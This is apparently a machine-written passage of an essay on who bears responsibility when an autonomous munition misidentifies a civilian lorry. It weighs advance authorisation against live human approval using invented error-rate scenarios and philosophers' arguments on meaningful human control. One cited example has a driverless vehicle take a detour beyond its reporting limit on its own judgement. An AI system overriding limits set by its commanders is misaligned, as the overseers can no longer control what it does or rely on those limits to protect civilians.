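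The reply depends on the commander knowing roughly what the risk is. Suppose the munition could learn, and that after a few attacks it matched 5 per cent of lorries to its profile instead of the 1 per cent that testers had measured. On the quiet road, with 20 lorries and four launchers, about 22 per cent of its matches would be lorries, but the commander had accepted a risk of about 5 per cent. Matthias's argument is strong in this case. An army can avoid the problem by freezing the software before each mission, and if it chooses not to, the people who made that choice have accepted a risk they couldn't measure.

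### Sharing responsibility

Several people can share responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes it, and Seumas Miller assigns a share to designers, manufacturers and operators if they knew of the danger.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use a bridge to explain how responsibility might be divided. A public authority decides how reliable the bridge must be, which they call its tolerance level. Engineers must build it to that level, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry when the limit was five, the driver is responsible, but if there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is. For the munition, senior officials would set the acceptable rate of errors, the manufacturer would have to meet it, and the commander would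 have to stay within the conditions the officials had assumed. A commander who broke those conditions by sending it over a market would be responsible, as the driver of the overweight lorry is.

Sharing blame helps only where somebody was at fault. If nobody did anything wrong, there is no blame to share, however many people were involved.

But it helps more than one might expect where the faults were small. Suppose four people each skipped a check that had a 30 per cent chance of revealing the problem with pipes. Each can truthfully say that their check would probably not have saved the driver. If the checks were independent, though, there was about a 76 per cent chance that at least one would have revealed the problem. An investigator who considered each person alone might excuse all four, even though the driver would probably have lived if they had all done their checks.

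Sharing responsibility can also fail in practice. According to Adam Mickiewicz University's summary, *A Moral Bind?* argues that philosophers have neglected how real armed forces assign responsibility and the incentives their commanders face. A colonel who would have to admit to approving a poor test has a reason to look for someone else's mistake. The people who owe an answer may therefore never have to give one, even when responsibility is divided fairly on paper, but this doesn't show that nobody is responsible.

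### Answering for soldiers

Commanders already answer for people whose actions they can't fully control. Himmelreich quotes the US Army's statement that commanders are responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, also argues that we can use existing practice to decide whom to blame. He regards the weapon as a tool, and points out that armies already divide responsibility for killing between soldiers and their commanders.

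However, a soldier can bear some of the blame, unlike a munition. If a soldier shoots a prisoner against orders, the soldier answers for the killing and the commander for any failure to train or supervise. If a munition replaces the soldier, only the commander's share remains. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are capable enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to be responsible for what they do.

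Simpson and Müller think the comparison with child soldiers counts against a responsibility gap. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and armed them, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. More generally, it is negligent to give someone a task beyond their competence. If you let a learner driver take a car out alone and they crash, their lack of skill makes you more responsible.

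They are right about Kony, but their argument for holding him responsible depends on its being wrong to give children weapons in the first place. If the munition were like a child, the commander would be responsible because nobody should have launched it, which is close to what Sparrow wanted to prove. Version A is defensible only if the munition is competent for the job it gets. It may be competent on a road with hardly any civilian traffic, but on a busy road, a munition that can't tell pipes from rocket tubes lacks the competence it needs, much like the learner driver.

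### Blame, duty and compensation

Simpson and Müller accept that careful work can still end in a death for which nobody deserves blame. They call this the "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap". If a flood that comes once in 300 years destroys a well-built bridge, nobody is at fault, because building every bridge to survive such floods would waste money that could save more lives elsewhere. But they think the maker of a malaria drug that occasionally causes hallucinations may owe its victims compensation, even if it was right to sell the drug.

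The same could be true of the driver's death. The war torts proposal already assumes that the state can owe his family money when nobody has done wrong. The army could also owe them an explanation and have a duty to correct the profile. Matthias describes a similar arrangement for ordinary accidents, whose costs society spreads through taxes and insurance.

One good objection is that drivers in the valley never agreed to this risk and, unlike people who use a bridge, seem to get nothing in return. Simpson and Müller compare them to the pedestrians in a version of *The Wind in the Willows* where only toads own cars. They answer that the drivers do benefit if the alternative is a more dangerous attack by humans. They therefore allow such weapons only if civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and that risk is as low as technology can make it.

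Version A will often fail this demanding standard. On the busy road, about 36 per cent of the munition's matches are lorries. If an officer with time to replay the video could catch 80 per cent of those errors without rejecting any launchers, only 10 per cent of strikes would hit lorries. A commander who could have used version B with such an officer couldn't call the munition's extra errors permissible.

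The other objection, which Sparrow raises, is that families don't learn why the driver died from being paid compensation. States seldom pay it anyway. An official could explain how the profile worked and why the commander thought the road was empty, but couldn't give a reason for choosing this particular lorry, because nobody chose it. That is a loss, but many families of people killed by stray shells suffer it too, and Sparrow doesn't think it makes artillery wrong.

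The gap argument therefore doesn't show that version A is always wrong. Its first premise is too strict if it requires control over each result. If control over the risk is enough, the premise is true but supports a much weaker objection to version A. A narrower worry remains about weapons whose error rates nobody can know.

### Tracking and tracing

Several philosophers have tried to say what kind of control would be enough. The usual term is "meaningful human control", which Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013 but did not define in much detail. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which Wood (2026) quotes and criticises in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*.

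**Tracking** requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. These include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. **Tracing** requires that the system's actions be traceable to a proper moral understanding held by at least one person involved.

In version A, the commander's reason for attacking a vehicle is that it fires rockets at the brigade. The munition responds to shape and heat, which usually go with rockets. It would also attack a launcher whose crew were waving a white flag. It therefore tracks the commander's reasons poorly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this will generally be true of autonomous weapons. Version A can still satisfy tracing if the commander has read the test results and understands what they mean for traffic on this road. If the commander signs without reading them, version A fails both tracking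 and tracing.

Version B can do better on tracking if the officer actually looks, because the officer is part of the system and can respond to the fact that the tubes are drainage pipes. If the officer has only ten seconds and one blurred picture, version B may respond to the same features as version A. If nobody told the officer about pipes, tracing to the officer is weak as well.

Wood objects that tracking is too strict a requirement. A thermostat can't detect that a sick colleague is coming to your office and needs it warmer, yet you control the temperature and are at fault if you forget to change it. A grenade can't respond to moral reasons either, and the law doesn't require it to. He is right if tracking is a test of the weapon alone, but it is more reasonable as a test of the whole arrangement of people, orders and machine. An order that keeps the munition away from the village makes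 the arrangement respond to the villagers' safety, even though the munition has no information about them. On this reading, the commander can account for some things the munition can't detect, but not for a family that drives into the valley after launch.

### Extending a will or replacing it

Wood prefers to ask how a machine affects its user's will. A will-extending system carries out what a competent user has decided, within limits the user has set, while a will-offloading system leads users to hand over the decision.

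Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can't distinguish tanks from bulldozers. A soldier who knows this sends it out at night, when bulldozers are unlikely to be working. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says, the weapon was still under meaningful human control, just as a grenade is when a soldier throws it into a building knowing that civilians might be inside. A user can control a weapon without controlling every outcome, and can still use it recklessly. He excludes weapons that learn in the field.

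Software that recommends targets is his typical case of offloading. Its recommendation comes first and so affects everything the human thinks afterwards, and people who regularly defer to it become "cogs in a machine". On this view, the commander's order can involve more human will than the officer's click, which reverses the usual ranking of the two versions.

Wood identifies a real danger, but his distinction fits ways of using a system better than types of system. He partly concedes this when he says that design and training can prevent offloading. An officer who opens the full video, rejects three recommendations and asks for a scout's report is using the software to extend their will. Commanders can offload too. If planning software suggests the valley, the two hours and the profile, and the commander accepts all three because they are already filled in, version A has the same fault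 that Wood finds in decision-support software. The fault occurs at 1345 instead of a few seconds before the strike.

### Meaningful human command

Military researchers Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would drop the word "control" altogether. In *Meaningful Human Command*, they argue that close control defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine and gives the enemy a radio link to jam. They take their title phrase from Devitt's paper on advance control directives but base their version on mission command, in which commanders explain what they want and why, set limits, and let subordinates decide how to do it. They argue that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. They would hold the whole military unit accountable rather than a single operator.

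Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with an invented rescue. A commander tells a driverless vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery and to report any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it partway through. Hepworth and colleagues think the system worked well, because the vehicle acted on the purpose of the order, which was to save a life.

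That seems sensible for an ambulance, but it would be dangerous for version A. Suppose the munition finds a vehicle that looks like a launcher 465 metres from the village, inside the 500-metre limit, and can't contact the brigade. If it may attack because the commander wants launchers destroyed, the limit no longer protects the village. Nobody can approve the attack halfway through, and approving it afterwards would only show that the commander didn't mind. A commander who gives a weapon that much freedom should answer for how the weapon uses it, but it is better to make limits that protect civilians absolute and allow discretion only on matters like the route.

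Mission command suits version B better because the officer is a human subordinate who can question the whole search as well as individual targets. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, which normally supports mission command, doesn't apply to machines. A commander can have confidence in a munition, but it can't warn them that an order was a mistake.

The claim that a chain of responsibility is always present also doesn't show that someone is at fault, because each person in the chain may have decided carefully. No one can reprimand or retrain a whole unit's conscience, so unit-level accountability still has to end with named people.

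Devitt sets stricter conditions for the commander, arguing that moral responsibility requires autonomy, knowledge and capability. A commander who received only part of the relevant information may therefore not be fully responsible for the directive. She also cites evidence that the medical directives on which she modelled the idea often fail because patients' conditions change in ways nobody planned for. A commander planning for a road in wartime has much the same problem.

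### The moral crumple zone

Sparrow thought that live approval would avoid the responsibility gap for a while, but that the gap could come back. His example was a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. Sparrow asked whether we could really hold the pilot responsible for firing when an icon was wrong.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has described how, in practice, the nearest human often absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew, who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, lost control.

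Devitt applies the idea to soldiers. She suggests adding a "cooked" apple to the good, bad and mad "apples" of military folklore. This is a sane and decent person whose role in a decision system has shrunk so far that they no longer understand or control what happens. She doesn't think such people are responsible for the result. An army can easily turn the officer in version B into a cooked apple by cutting the time for each approval while keeping the officer's name on the record.

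The busy road shows how poorly blame can match control. Suppose software there recommends an average of 3.6 launchers and 2 lorries, and nobody wrongly rejects a launcher.

| What changes | Who can change it | Approved strikes that hit lorries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the officer approves everything | | 36% |
| The officer glances at each picture and catches 10% of errors | Officer | 33% |
| The profile matches half as many lorries | Developer | 22% |
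| The officer has time to replay each video and catches 80% of errors | Commander, then officer | 10% |
| The search moves to tracks with 20 lorries and as many launchers | Commander | 5% |

The commander can reduce the share of wrong strikes by about thirty percentage points by choosing a different place to search, whereas a hurried officer who tries hard can reduce it by only about three. Yet the officer's name is on the approval. The commander isn't necessarily at fault, since the commander may not have known how busy the road was, but an inquiry that examines only the officer leaves out the person who could have done more to prevent the error.

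Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement, especially when they fear that a faster enemy will beat them. A commander can blame the officer who approved the action, and that officer can blame the system that recommended it.

### Which arrangement is fairer

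Advance authorisation is fairer when the person who signs has real power over the risk. The commander in version A needs accurate error rates, recent information about traffic, a munition that won't change in flight, and the freedom not to launch it. Himmelreich, too, applies his argument only to commanders who have a genuine choice. When all four conditions hold, the person we are inclined to blame could have prevented the harm. Without them, the commander can become a crumple zone too. If a higher headquarters orders the brigade to use the munition and passes on test results from an empty desert, the commander who signs the order has little more control over the risk than an officer who clicks to approve in a hurry.

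Live approval is fairer when the officer can discover something about the lorry that the commander couldn't have known. An officer who has two minutes, a clear video and a warning about pipes but doesn't bother to look deserves more blame than the commander. If the officer has only ten seconds, approval mostly adds a person to blame.

The drivers' safety matters as well as fairness to soldiers. On the busy road, blame might always fall on the right person under version A while 36 per cent of attacks hit lorries. A well-run version B would hit far fewer, even if inquiries sometimes blamed the wrong officer, so the drivers would have good reason to prefer it. But if the brigade can't give its officers enough time to look, it should stop presenting their clicks as decisions. The commander should then either call off the search or sign for the strikes in advance and answer for them, as the commander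 in version A would.
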